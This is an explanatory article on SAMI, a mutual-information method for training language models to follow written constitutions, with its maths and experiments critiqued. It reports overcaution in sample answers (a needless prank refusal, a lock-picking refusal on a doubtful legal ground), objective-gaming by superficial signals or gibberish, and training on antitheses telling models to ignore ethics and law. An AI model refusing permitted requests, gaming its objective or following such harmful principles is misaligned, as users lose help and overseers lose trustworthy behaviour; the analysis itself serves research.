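# SAMI: training language models to follow written principles without preference labels

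## What SAMI is and how it differs from constitutional AI

SAMI (Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information) is a method for training a language model to follow written instructions about how it should answer. One model, the principle writer, writes a few principles, such as "keep summaries concise", and the opposite of each, called its antithesis. These are combined into several constitutions. One might ask for a short and complete summary, and another for a rambling summary that leaves things out. The model in training answers the same query under different constitutions. Training then makes each answer more probable under the constitution used to generate it than under the others. SAMI uses no human-written example answers and no labels from people or models marking one answer as better than another.

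Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) at Stanford University posted *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* as a preprint in April 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that December. They seem to have expanded the paper in between. The abstract on their laboratory's website covers only models from Mistral AI, while the conference abstract adds an experiment with Llama 3 70B, a larger model that Meta released in the same month as the preprint.

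### The training SAMI tries to do without

Developers usually build a chat assistant from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that a base model may repeat a question, make up further questions, or add background instead of answering. So developers train it further on example requests with good answers to copy, which is called supervised fine-tuning. A base model that follows requests after this training, or after training on feedback, is called an instruction-tuned model.

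Feedback mostly takes the form of preference labels. Someone reads two answers to the same request and records which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these labels to train a separate reward model to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. The assistant then writes new answers, and training pushes it towards the ones that score well, often with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is simpler because it skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the labelled pairs, but it still requires those labels.

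Collecting the pairs takes a lot of human work. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) report in *SALMON* that Meta's Llama 2 Chat used 27,540 human-written demonstrations and about 1.4 million human preference labels.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

Constitutional AI was an earlier attempt to replace some of this labelling with written rules. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, described it in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted an assistant that refuses harmful requests and explains why, trained without any human labels about harm.

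For constitutional AI, researchers began with a model that RLHF had already made helpful, and which would help with more or less anything. They gave it requests meant to draw out bad behaviour, then used prewritten instructions to prompt it to criticise its own answer and rewrite it without the harmful content. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app for the job. In its rewrite, the model calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it. The researchers ran four rounds of criticism and rewriting on each request, drawing one of 16 principles at random for each round. The criticisms were often inaccurate, but the first rewrite usually removed most of the harm anyway. For large models, skipping the criticism made no noticeable difference.

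In the last step of the supervised half, the researchers fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

The reinforcement learning half of constitutional AI works like RLHF, except that a model does the labelling. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful request. Another model, usually a base model, is given the request, the two answers marked A and B, and a principle for choosing the less harmful one. The probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" become the preference label, so the label also records how strong the preference is. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and then trained the assistant to score well on it.

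Constitutional AI replaced all the human labels for harmlessness but kept those for helpfulness. The reward model learned from 182,831 machine-made comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still supplied more than two in five of the labels. The model that wrote the first answers and the rewrites had also learned from human feedback. Bai and colleagues acknowledge their reliance on human helpfulness labels. They expected that extensive prompting alone could make a base model helpful and able to follow instructions, but they left that to future work, and SAMI is one attempt at something close to it.

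Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution, but the procedure has changed considerably. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a document that explains the reasons behind them. Claude now uses that document to produce training conversations, answers and rankings of possible answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training on synthetic documents about the constitution, fine-tuning on answers that fit it, and reinforcement learning in varied settings. For one dataset, in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas, Claude rewrote every draft answer using the relevant part of the constitution. The model trained with this step misbehaved in about 1% of test scenarios, compared with 19% for the model trained without it. The rewriting step derives from the 2022 method, and the rankings still record which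 answer is better.

### Where the two methods part

| | Constitutional AI (2022) | SAMI (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the principles | Researchers | A language model, on themes that researchers choose |
| Where the principles appear | In the prompts for criticism, rewriting and labelling; the finished assistant answers without them | In the trained model's own prompt, during training and afterwards |
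| Training signal | Rewritten answers to copy, then a reward model's scores | How much more probable each answer is under its own constitution than under another |
| Reward model | Yes | No |
| What marks an answer as better | Machine labels for harmlessness, human labels for helpfulness | No label or score |

The entry on who writes the principles slightly understates the human work in SAMI. The prompt to the principle writer names the two themes, such as helpful and harmless, and asks for definitions and antitheses. Claude Opus wrote the principles for the dialogue experiment, but they were longer than the researchers wanted, so the researchers shortened them by hand. They left the summarization principles as the models wrote them. This is very little human work compared with a million preference labels, but the abstract's claim that SAMI needs no "human oversight" is somewhat overstated.

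Constitutional AI trains one set of values into the assistant, which follows them whether or not the prompt mentions them. SAMI instead trains the model to follow whatever constitution is in the prompt. The researchers envision, for example, a company deploying a model with its own instructions in a system message, which the model then follows.

SAMI therefore gives all its constitutions equal weight. The constitutions that Mistral 7B Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, wrote for summarization include one for brief, thorough summaries and one for summaries that are "lengthy and include unnecessary details" and omit important information. During training, a bad summary that the model wrote under the second constitution counts exactly as much as a good summary that it wrote under the first. In the dialogue experiment, the antithesis of harmlessness was an instruction to answer every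 request directly and disregard ethics and law, and training also strengthened the link between that instruction and the matching behaviour. Fränken and colleagues concede that their approach could help to train models that follow harmful principles, and they kept the dialogue answers out of their public repository to prevent misuse.

Someone introduces a preference for good answers only after training, by putting the desirable constitution in the prompt. Whether SAMI makes a model follow principles more closely is therefore a separate question from whether it makes the model better. The paper's main results address the first question. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the trained Mistral 7B's answers as fitting the desired principles better than the base model's in 66% to 77% of comparisons.

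The researchers made one small exception to SAMI's neutrality about which answers are worth learning from. When they collected dialogue answers for training, they discarded those that began with "I'm sorry", a crude filter meant to keep the model from overlearning evasive replies.

### Neighbouring methods

The method most similar to SAMI is reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) also had a model answer under two opposed prompts, such as descriptions of a harmless and a harmful assistant. They labelled the answer from the good prompt as better without looking at it, then trained a reward model and applied reinforcement learning as usual. They used the same contrast between prompts as SAMI, but used it to create preference labels.

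The automatic label is the weak point because it can be wrong. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that models misunderstand instructions and sampling is random, so the good prompt does not guarantee the better answer. This objection does not directly apply to SAMI, which does not label either answer as better, but SAMI has a similar problem. If the constitution asks for a brief summary and the model writes a long one, SAMI still treats that summary as the right match for the constitution.

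Sun and colleagues kept the reward model but trained it to score answers against whatever principles it is given. They included negated principles as well as positive ones in its training so that it could also handle prohibitions. Their assistant needed 31 human-written principles and six worked examples, but no human preference labels.

Two other projects used no reward models or preference labels. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and human raters found the model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. Lin and colleagues did no training. They gave base models a system prompt and three worked examples, and strong base models prompted this way matched or beat some instruction-tuned versions. Both approaches depend on carefully written or selected examples, a dependence SAMI was meant to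 remove.

### The hypothesis behind SAMI

SAMI supplies neither examples nor judgements, and the authors attribute its improvement mostly to what base models have already learned. They hypothesize that these models have "a weak statistical connection" between principles in ordinary language and the behaviour that would satisfy them. This is plausible, since passages that follow a request for brevity in the training text presumably tend to be brief. A base model should then find a short summary slightly more probable after such a request, and SAMI's training only has to strengthen that tendency.

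Two details in the paper fit this account. Before any training, the estimate of the link was above zero in every base model for which the paper reports a starting value. And the final version of Mistral 7B is only six parameter updates from the base model, which is very few for teaching a new skill.

Zhou and colleagues proposed the wider idea, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It states that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style or format to use with people. Lin and colleagues tested this more directly. They took answers from an instruction-tuned Llama 2 model and checked what the base model would have written at each token (a word or a piece of one). The base model's most likely token was the same 77.7% of the time. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic, such as greetings, connecting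 words and safety disclaimers.

Critics have objected that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more training, which would be odd if the model already had the ability. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to settle what the claim means. They asked how short a program with access to a model's weights can be and still reach a given score on a task. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. But getting the best performance from a base model typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. So a base model can have an ability that still takes a large program to bring out.

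This supports SAMI's premise only indirectly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured mathematics, translation and general instruction-following, and a model could do well on all of these without distinguishing a constitution from its near-opposite. SAMI needs a base model that can already make this distinction. Fränken and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation, along with the need for principles broad enough to produce a contrast. If a base model writes the same summary whichever constitution it is given, there is no link between constitution and answer for the training to strengthen.

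## The mathematical argument: what the training maximizes

SAMI trains a model so that a reader who sees a query and an answer can more easily tell which constitution was in the prompt. A reader choosing between two constitutions can only guess at random if the model ignores the one it was given, but will nearly always guess right if the model follows it closely. Conditional mutual information is the standard measure of how easy this guess is.

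### Conditional mutual information

Write X for the query, C for the constitution and Y for the answer. Then

I(Y; C | X) = E [ ln ( p(y | x, c) / p(y | x) ) ]

Here p(y | x, c) is the probability of answer y when constitution c is in the prompt, and p(y | x) is the average of that probability over all the constitutions that could have been in the prompt. E is an average over queries, constitutions and answers. An answer adds a lot to this average if it is much more probable under its own constitution than under a typical one. The logarithms are natural, so the value is in nats. For two equally likely constitutions, it ranges from 0, when the answer carries no information about the constitution, to ln 2 = 0.693 nats (one bit), when the answer always identifies the constitution.

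The query has to be held fixed because answers also contain information about queries. A recipe for pumpkin pie shows that someone asked about pumpkin pie, which has nothing to do with following principles. *InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes the quantity as the average information that Y and C share "while excluding the influence of X".

Fränken and colleagues call this quantity intractable. One difficulty is computing p(y | x), the probability of an answer averaged over all possible constitutions. In their experiment with Llama 3 70B, each constitution combined two of 15 training principles, with each principle in its original or opposite form. This gives 420 possible constitutions, and an exact average would require scoring every answer under all of them. SAMI instead compares two constitutions at a time and maximizes a lower bound on the quantity.

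### The bound and its ceiling

The bound comes from InfoNCE, a loss that dates from 2018 and rewards a model for picking the true pair out of a set of mismatched ones. For one query x, take K constitutions c₁ to c_K and let yⱼ be the answer written under cⱼ. The model's probability for an answer is π. SAMI's objective has two parts. The contrast over constitutions is

(1/K) Σⱼ ln [ π(yⱼ | x, cⱼ) / ( (1/K) Σₖ π(yⱼ | x, cₖ) ) ]

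This takes each answer and compares its probability under its own constitution with its average probability under all K. The contrast over answers (the paper calls them responses) is

(1/K) Σⱼ ln [ π(yⱼ | x, cⱼ) / ( (1/K) Σₖ π(yₖ | x, cⱼ) ) ]

For each constitution, this contrast compares the probability of its own answer with the average probability of all K answers. The objective is the mean of the two contrasts, averaged over queries. Fränken and colleagues say that combining them gives a more stable estimate. They took the idea from CLIP, a method for matching images to captions.

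Neither contrast can exceed ln K. The numerator π(yⱼ | x, cⱼ) is one of the K nonnegative terms averaged in the denominator, so it is at most K times that average, and the logarithm of the ratio is at most ln K. The ceiling is 0.693 nats with two constitutions and 1.386 nats, or 2 bits, with all four from the dialogue experiment. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, point out that the bound must therefore be loose whenever the true mutual information exceeds ln K.

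The ceiling also affects training. Once every correct match in a two-way comparison is ahead by 10 nats, the loss is about 0.00005 and the model can learn almost nothing more from that comparison, even if the answer still follows its constitution fairly poorly.

### The algorithm

One iteration of SAMI goes like this:

1. Take a batch of 128 queries and draw two constitutions for each.
2. Have the previous iteration's model answer each query under each constitution. In the first iteration this is the base model.
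3. Take a fresh copy of the base model and compute the log-probability of both answers under both constitutions, which gives a 2 × 2 table for each query.
4. Compute the loss from the rows and columns of the table. The target is the identity matrix, which has ones where an answer meets its own constitution and zeros elsewhere.
5. Update the copy once per batch, then use it to write the answers for the next iteration.

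The copy in step 3 always starts from the base model, so updates do not accumulate, and only the answers carry over from one iteration to the next. For the two Mistral AI models, the three iterations used two, four and six batches, and Llama 3 70B used twice as many. The researchers alternated between two halves of the dataset so that a model would not write training answers to queries it had just trained on.

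Here is the calculation for one query, with log-probabilities made up for the purpose:

| | Answer y₁ (written under c₁) | Answer y₂ (written under c₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution c₁ | −20 | −22 |
| Constitution c₂ | −21 | −19 |

The row loss is a function of the contrast over answers. Under c₁, y₁ scores 2 nats higher than y₂, so its share of the row's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881, and the loss is −ln 0.881 = 0.127. Under c₂, the correct answer also scores 2 nats higher, so the loss is again 0.127, and the mean over the two rows is 0.127.

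The column loss compares constitutions for each answer. The log-probability of answer y₁ is 1 nat higher under its own constitution than under the other, which gives a share of 0.731 and a loss of 0.313. For y₂ the difference is 3 nats, which gives a share of 0.953 and a loss of 0.049. The mean loss is 0.181.

The full loss is the mean of 0.127 and 0.181, or 0.154. The estimate of mutual information is the ceiling minus this loss, ln 2 − 0.154 = 0.539 nats. A cross-entropy loss cannot be negative, so the estimate cannot exceed ln 2.

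### Does the derivation hold?

Existing proofs support the contrast over constitutions. Poole and colleagues proved that InfoNCE is a lower bound on mutual information for any scoring function, though a poor one makes the bound looser. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) contains a proof for the conditional version.

But the proof concerns the process that wrote the answers, which in SAMI is the previous iteration's model, while the scores come from the copy being trained. So within an iteration, the updates only improve the scoring of a fixed set of answers. The information in the answers can change only when the updated model writes new ones. SAMI relies on the same weights being used for both scoring and writing. If training makes a short summary more probable after a request for brevity, the model should also write short summaries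 more often.

The researchers departed further from the theory when they generated the answers. The formula calls for answers sampled from the model's distribution, but Fränken and colleagues used temperature 0 throughout, so the model always took its most probable next token and each query and constitution yielded one fixed answer. With that procedure, the true information is zero if the two answers are identical and ln 2, about 0.693, if they differ by even one word, because a reader who knows the procedure can then identify the constitution with certainty. When the answers differ, an estimate of 0.539 is a correct but useless lower bound on 0.693, and it is not a guaranteed bound for the model's ordinary sampling. The researchers also generated the answers with a longer prompt than the one used for scoring, which included a formatting example that they dropped during training.

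The contrast over answers needs an extra assumption. The authors derive it from the probability of the constitution given the answer, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to π(y | x, c) / P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the answer's overall probability across constitutions. They assume that P(y | x) is the same for all the sampled answers, so it cancels.

This is rarely true. Even in the small example above, y₂ is about twice as probable overall as y₁, and keeping P(y | x) in the calculation would change the row loss from 0.127 to 0.156. Real answers can differ far more in probability, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer. Suppose a short summary has log-probability −20 under "be brief" and −25 under "be lengthy", while a long one has −90 and −80. Each summary is more probable under its own constitution than under the other constitution, so the column loss is almost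 zero. But under "be lengthy" the short summary is ahead of the long one by 55 nats because it is short, which makes the row loss very large. The paper mentions normalizing by average length, which introduces its own length bias.

Poole and colleagues' proof holds for any scoring function, so a wrong assumption about P(y | x) should only loosen the bound. But the proof also requires independent draws, in which the same constitution can come up twice. SAMI's two constitutions are supposed to contrast, so presumably they always differ, and then the contrast over answers can exceed the mutual information. Suppose there are only two constitutions, and a model answers "yes" 80% of the time under one and 20% under the other. The mutual information is 0.193 nats, and the contrast over constitutions has the same average. The contrast over answers averages 0.264, because it compares two answers already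 known to come from different constitutions, which is more evidence than one answer provides. SAMI's mean of the two contrasts is 0.228, which is higher than the mutual information it is meant to bound from below.

Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) object to InfoNCE more generally in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*. They prove that it is a tight bound on a different quantity, a generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how well one can pick the true candidate out of K. With independently drawn candidates, this divergence is below the mutual information for any finite K. If the mutual information is 2 bits, InfoNCE is at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 with 64. With two candidates, as in SAMI's training, their formula gives a maximum of 0.68 bits.

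They also built a corrected version that estimates mutual information much more accurately, and trained a small image-recognition network with each. The ordinary loss gave 65.98% accuracy and the corrected one 65.74%, so a loss can work well for training even if it estimates mutual information poorly.

Readers therefore should not treat the SAMI paper's information values as amounts of information, or compare values obtained with different numbers of constitutions. The training may still work, since picking the right constitution is a sensible task whatever the score is called. But the image experiment is not evidence that it does. Ryu and colleagues tested whether a network learned features useful for classifying pictures, which is a very different task from writing text that follows instructions. *ENIGMA* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2025) takes a reasonable middle course by reusing SAMI's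 row and column losses as one part of a larger training method, without treating the result as a calibrated estimate of mutual information.

### What the objective leaves out

SAMI's loss gives its constitutions equal weight. In the worked example, swapping c₁ and c₂ along with their answers leaves the loss unchanged. Two of the four constitutions in the dialogue experiment contain the antithesis of harmlessness, so with uniform sampling, about half the answers in the comparisons come from a model that has been told to ignore ethics.

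Xiao and colleagues show that DPO, like SAMI, can be written as InfoNCE. In their version, C records whether an answer was preferred or rejected, so raising the mutual information between Y and C teaches the model a preference. In SAMI, C records only which constitution was in the prompt, so the training uses no preference labels.

SAMI could be used to train models on harmful principles. Fränken and colleagues reply that the ability to follow principles is more likely to help developers steer models through system messages, making them "more robust to misuse". That is plausible when a company controls the system message, but much less reassuring when anyone can download the model's weights, since the user then writes the system message too. They report no experiment that tests the claim.

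A model can also be responsive to a constitution without obeying it. Mutual information is high whenever the answers reveal which constitution the model was given, by whatever means. A model that wrote long summaries when asked for short ones, and short ones when asked for long ones, would score perfectly on the definition. So would a model that opened every answer under c₁ with "Sure" and every answer under c₂ with "Certainly". Training presumably moves the model toward obeying the constitution because the base model already leans that way, but the objective does not rule out simpler signals.

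Some of the paper's sample answers look like such signals. The helpfulness principle asks for responses that are "detailed and insightful". The trained Mistral 7B describes its pumpkin pie recipe as "detailed and insightful", but the recipe is about as detailed as the base model's. In another answer, it declines to suggest illegal pranks "as per the constitution". Phrases like these make the constitution easy to guess but do little for the user.

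The objective also does not weight principles by importance. In *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings*, Govande (2024) applied SAMI to mathematics with two principles, "think step by step" and "write in LaTeX" (a typesetting language). Only the first helps much in getting the right answer, and Govande suspects that treating them alike makes the training less effective.

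### Over-optimization

Fränken and colleagues warn that training for too long can make the model forget what it knew and produce "gibberish". The worked example suggests one way this could happen. Subtracting 100 from all four log-probabilities leaves both losses unchanged, because they depend only on differences. The model can therefore reduce the loss while making all of its original, readable answers less probable, and the lost probability must go to other text. Xiao and colleagues describe the same weakness in DPO, which also trains on relative probabilities. When they trained Mistral 7B with DPO, the probability of the preferred answers fell.

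The estimate does not reveal this, because two nonsense strings can identify their constitutions perfectly well as long as they differ from each other. In *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, Nam, Li and Jaques (2026) use a fixed reference model partly because of concern about this kind of gaming.

SAMI addresses this by stopping training early, after the handful of updates described above, and by keeping each update small with a learning rate of 0.0000005.

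The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which is common in RLHF and penalizes the model for moving too far from the starting model. The authors left it out because it made the algorithm more complicated and "did not help in initial testing". They give no figures for those tests, but the result is not surprising, because after six tiny updates the model has probably not moved far enough for a penalty to do much. A penalty might well matter in a longer run. Without one, someone has to choose the number of updates by hand, and a number that is safe for one model and dataset may be too many for another.

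### Two preconditions

The loss shows why SAMI needs a base model that already connects principles with behaviour. If the model writes the same answer word for word under both constitutions, the loss for one column of the table falls as that text becomes more probable under c₁, and the loss for the other column falls as it becomes more probable under c₂. The total loss is then lowest when the text is equally probable under both, so if anything the query trains the model to ignore the difference between the constitutions. If the answers differ only by chance, training can reinforce that chance difference. Govande had a version of this problem with a small base model whose answers gave too little signal to train on.

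The principles must also differ enough to change the answer, and whether they do depends partly on the query. Two constitutions that differ only on how to handle illegal requests should produce the same pumpkin pie recipe, so the model learns nothing useful from that comparison. Of the six possible pairs among the four dialogue constitutions, four differ in only one principle.

It also depends on how the principle writer words the opposites. Seneque and colleagues at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation used the broadcaster's editorial policies as principles and had a language model write the negative versions. The first set relied on simple negation and reused much of the original wording, as in "yield editorial control". On 1,000 reasoning problems, the InfoNCE bound between good answers and these negative principles was still 0.62 bits for a small Gemma 3 model, compared with 1.40 bits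 for the real principles. After they had the negatives rewritten to describe a different way of proceeding, the bound fell to zero for the negatives and did not change for the real principles.

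## The authors' experiments on dialogue and summarization

Fränken and colleagues tested SAMI in three experiments, one on dialogue and two on summarization. The models they used date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the results are now of historical interest. The experiments are still the fullest test of the method by its designers.

### The shared design

The researchers used the first 250 queries from each test set. In the first two experiments, both models in a comparison answered each query with the same desirable constitution in the prompt, such as the one with principles for helpful and harmless answers. GPT-4 (June 2023 version) then judged the answers. It read the constitution, the query and the two answers in random order, wrote a comparison of up to 100 words, and picked the answer "more aligned" with the constitution. The win rate is the share of queries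 on which it picked the trained model's answer.

Each model trained for three iterations. Every iteration starts again from the base model, so the final Mistral 7B is only six gradient steps (parameter updates) from it, and those steps used 768 queries.

The researchers compared the trained models with the base model and with Mistral 7B Instruct, a version of Mistral 7B that went through ordinary instruction tuning. The comparison with the base model shows what the training changed, but a base model is a poor assistant, so beating it is fairly easy.

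### Experiment 1: dialogue

The queries came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that Anthropic released for training assistants with human feedback. Its "helpful" part contains ordinary requests, and its "harmless" part contains mostly requests that could draw a harmful answer. The researchers kept only the user's first message from each conversation and discarded the preference labels. They trained Mistral 7B with principles that Claude Opus had written.

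After three iterations, the trained model beat the base model on 66% of the helpful queries and 77% of the harmless ones. Against Mistral 7B Instruct, its win rates started below 50% and ended at 54% and 57%. (The abstract gives 55% to 57%, probably because of rounding.) Fränken and colleagues conclude that "SAMI aligns models better than instruction tuning", but win rates of 54% and 57% are weak support for that claim.

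In the paper's main example, a user asks how to pick a lock. The base model gives instructions, beginning with a tension wrench and a set of picks. The trained model replies that "picking locks is illegal in most jurisdictions" and suggests a licensed locksmith. The trained model's answer fits the constitution better, because the model is supposed to suggest alternatives when a request is illegal, unethical or potentially harmful.

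The trained model's answer may not be better. Its legal claim is doubtful, since picking your own lock is legal in most of the United States, for example. Someone who wanted to learn lock-picking as a hobby would get only a refusal and a false reason for it.

Training also led the model to answer a harmless request that the base model needlessly refused. When a user asks for pranks with a pen, the base model says it cannot provide any information on them, while the trained model offers five harmless ideas, although the fifth repeats the first word for word. When a user asks for the actor Ryan Reynolds's email address, both models decline and suggest other ways to reach him. The trained model uses more than twice as many words and says that sharing personal information is "not within the scope of my constitution".

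### Length bias

The dialogue training generally made answers longer, which makes the win rates harder to interpret because language models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues) divides the win rate into two components. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. The amount of information in the answer does depend on length, so a trained model can gain wins just by writing more.

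Fränken and colleagues attribute the extra length to the way they normalize answers by average length in the loss, which they say implicitly rewards longer answers, as DPO does. This is probably not the whole explanation, because answers got shorter in the summarization experiment, which used the same loss. The helpfulness principle calls for depth and detail, while one of the summarization principles calls for brevity, so a model that follows its constitution more closely should write longer dialogue answers and shorter summaries.

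The researchers corrected the dialogue win rates by separating the queries on which the trained model's answer was longer than the base model's from the rest. They computed the win rate in each group and averaged the two, weighting the groups equally regardless of size.

Suppose the trained model's answer is longer on 200 of the 250 queries and wins 75% of those, while it wins 50% of the other 50. The raw win rate is 70%, but the corrected rate, which is the average of the two groups' win rates, is 62.5%. This average cancels out the judge's preference for length if that preference raises the win rate in the first group as much as it lowers it in the second.

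That correction is reasonable but rough, since it treats an answer three words longer the same as one three times as long. It also increases the random error, because the small group counts as much as the large one. In the made-up example, the standard error rises from 2.9 to 3.9 percentage points. And it may remove some deserved wins, since the judge can legitimately prefer a longer answer when the constitution calls for detail.

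It is also unclear how the researchers corrected for length in the comparison with Mistral 7B Instruct. The main text describes splitting the answers by length relative to the base model's answer, but the appendix refers only to "the baseline". If the researchers used the base model's length in both comparisons, they did not directly correct for the difference in length between SAMI's answers and Mistral 7B Instruct's. This matters because Mistral 7B Instruct's answers were initially longer, and its advantage in the early iterations was larger before the correction.

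Win rates against the base model at later iterations are higher without the length correction than with it. The 66% and 77% win rates include the correction, so length alone is unlikely to explain them.

### Experiment 2: summaries and a weaker principle writer

The second experiment used TL;DR, OpenAI's dataset of Reddit posts for summarization. The principles were that summaries should be concise and comprehensive. The researchers trained Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, a larger base model from the same company.

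They also tested whether SAMI needs a model as strong as Claude Opus to write its principles. If it did, it would depend on someone having already aligned a stronger model. They ran the experiment once with principles written by Claude Opus and once with principles written by Mistral 7B Instruct, a much weaker model.

| Model trained | Principle writer | Win rate against its own base model | Win rate against Mistral 7B Instruct |
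|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 71% | 47% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 63% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | Claude Opus | 70% | 44% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Claude Opus | 62% | 68% |

The 63% figure is from the preprint, and the conference version reports 62%. The researchers did not correct these win rates for length because the constitution includes an instruction to write short summaries.

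The weak principle writer did about as well as the strong one. Their results never differed by more than three percentage points, which is within the random error. This is useful for anyone who wants to run SAMI without a frontier model, but the task was easy. The researchers had already named the two themes, and a weak model can write that summaries "should be brief and to the point". Claude Opus's sentence expressing the same idea was several times as long but apparently worked no better. A weak principle writer might do much worse with themes that need careful definition, such as fairness or honesty.

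The 65% highlighted in the abstract comes from comparing the trained Mixtral 8x7B with Mistral 7B Instruct, a smaller model. Mixtral was already slightly above 50% in this comparison before SAMI training, so part of the 65% reflects the better base model. The 62% or 63% against Mixtral's own base model is a fairer measure of what SAMI added. When the SAMI-trained and instruction-tuned models shared a base model, as with Mistral 7B, the SAMI version lost slightly with either principle writer.

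Some of the gain over the base models may also have little to do with principles. In one of the paper's samples, a man writes about his girlfriend's jealousy of his past relationships. The base Mistral 7B repeats one sentence about her until the text breaks off, while the trained model writes a normal four-sentence summary. Any judge would prefer the second, whatever the constitution asked for. The paper does not report how many of the base model's summaries failed like this, so it is hard to tell how much of the 71% comes from following the principles better and how much from no longer producing broken summaries.

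Other samples show the kind of change SAMI was meant to produce. The base Mixtral summarizes a post about a breakup in four sentences, including a long one about the girl the writer expected to marry. The trained Mixtral covers the loneliness, the struggle to move on and the fear of the future in three short sentences. Its summary is more concise but omits the detail about marriage, which a reader looking for a comprehensive summary might want.

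### Experiment 3: twenty principles and a larger model

The first two experiments each used two principles, and the researchers tested the models on the principles they had trained them on. A model could do well by learning one or two habits, such as writing shorter summaries. The third experiment is a better test of whether SAMI teaches a model to follow principles in general.

Claude Opus wrote twenty principles for summaries, each with its antithesis. Some were ordinary, such as being coherent or objective, and others required emojis, Shakespearean language or as much pirate jargon as possible. The researchers built the constitutions for training Llama 3 70B from the first fifteen principles and kept the last five for testing. They expected the variety to prevent overfitting, so they doubled the number of batches, leaving the final model twelve gradient steps from its base model.

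They also tried a chain-of-thought version, in which the model writes out how it will apply the constitution before writing the summary.

| | Win rate on the fifteen training principles | Win rate on the five held-out principles |
|---|---|---|
| Without chain-of-thought | 60% | 63% |
| With chain-of-thought | 68% | 67% |

All four figures compare the trained model with the base Llama 3 70B. The trained model did about as well on principles it hadn't seen in training as on those it had, which is the paper's best evidence that SAMI strengthens a general ability. The sample constitutions also include antitheses, such as "Summaries should use only text", so the model had to follow instructions nobody had chosen as desirable.

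The held-out principles are fairly similar to the training ones, however. Going by the order of the list, the held-out principles are for satirical, philosophical, motivational, analytical and sarcastic summaries, while the training principles include ones for humorous, skeptical, empathetic and scientific summaries. Most of the principles are about tone, and all apply to summaries of Reddit posts. A model that generalizes from humour to sarcasm might not generalize to a principle about when to keep a secret, or to a different task.

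The benefit of chain-of-thought is plausible but less certain. The eight-point gain on the training principles is a little under two standard errors if the two results are treated as independent, and the four-point gain on the held-out principles is about one.

The samples suggest that Llama 3 70B could already do much of what the constitutions asked. Given a sad post about a breakup and an instruction to be empathetic and talk like a pirate, the base model writes fluent pirate speech, but it consoles and advises the writer and summarizes little. The trained model retells the writer's story in pirate speech, which is closer to a summary, and adds some encouragement. When told to be as minimalist as possible, the trained model writes, "Person feels confused after long-term relationship. Wants advice on how to flirt/date." The base model takes two full sentences to say roughly the same thing.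 In both cases, training adjusted skills the model already had, which fits the authors' hypothesis about base models.

### The reported information values

The authors also report the estimated mutual information between constitutions and answers, as a "sanity check". In the dialogue experiment, the base Mistral 7B started at 1.27 on helpfulness queries and 1.91 on harmlessness queries. It makes sense that the second value is higher, because both principles affect the answer to a harmful request, while the harmlessness principle should make little difference to the answer when someone asks for a recipe.

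The paper doesn't give a unit for these values. With four constitutions, the estimate cannot exceed 1.386 nats, or 2 bits. If the researchers used the published formula and compared all four constitutions, 1.91 cannot be in nats, but it could be in bits. The code printed in the paper uses natural logarithms, which would give nats, but that code computes the training loss, and the evaluation may have worked differently. Anyone using the values should first check the unit in the released evaluation code.

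If the values are in bits, the base model started at 1.91 out of a maximum of 2 on harmless queries. It had only 0.09 bits left to gain, yet these queries produced the highest win rate in the paper, 77%. On summaries with the weak principle writer, the base models started at 0.10 and 0.19 and had far more room to improve, but the final win rates were lower, at 71% and 63%. So the starting value seems to be a poor guide to how much training will help. It would also be strange to call 1.91 bits a "weak" connection between principles and behaviour, although the description suits the summarization values.

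### How solid are the win rates?

Fränken and colleagues show error bars and include significance tests in the conference version, but a rough calculation is enough to separate the strong results from the weak ones. With 250 queries and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points. Even the lowest win rate over a base model, Llama 3 70B's 60%, is about three standard errors above chance.

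The comparison with instruction tuning is much closer. The 54% on helpful queries is only 1.3 standard errors above chance, which could easily be luck, and the 57% on harmless queries is 2.2 above. Pooling the two gives 55.5% on 500 queries, which is some evidence of a small advantage for SAMI, before allowing for the extra error from the length correction. But the trained Mistral 7B also scored 47% and 44% on summaries. The four results average 50.5%, so SAMI and instruction tuning perform about equally on these tasks for Mistral 7B.

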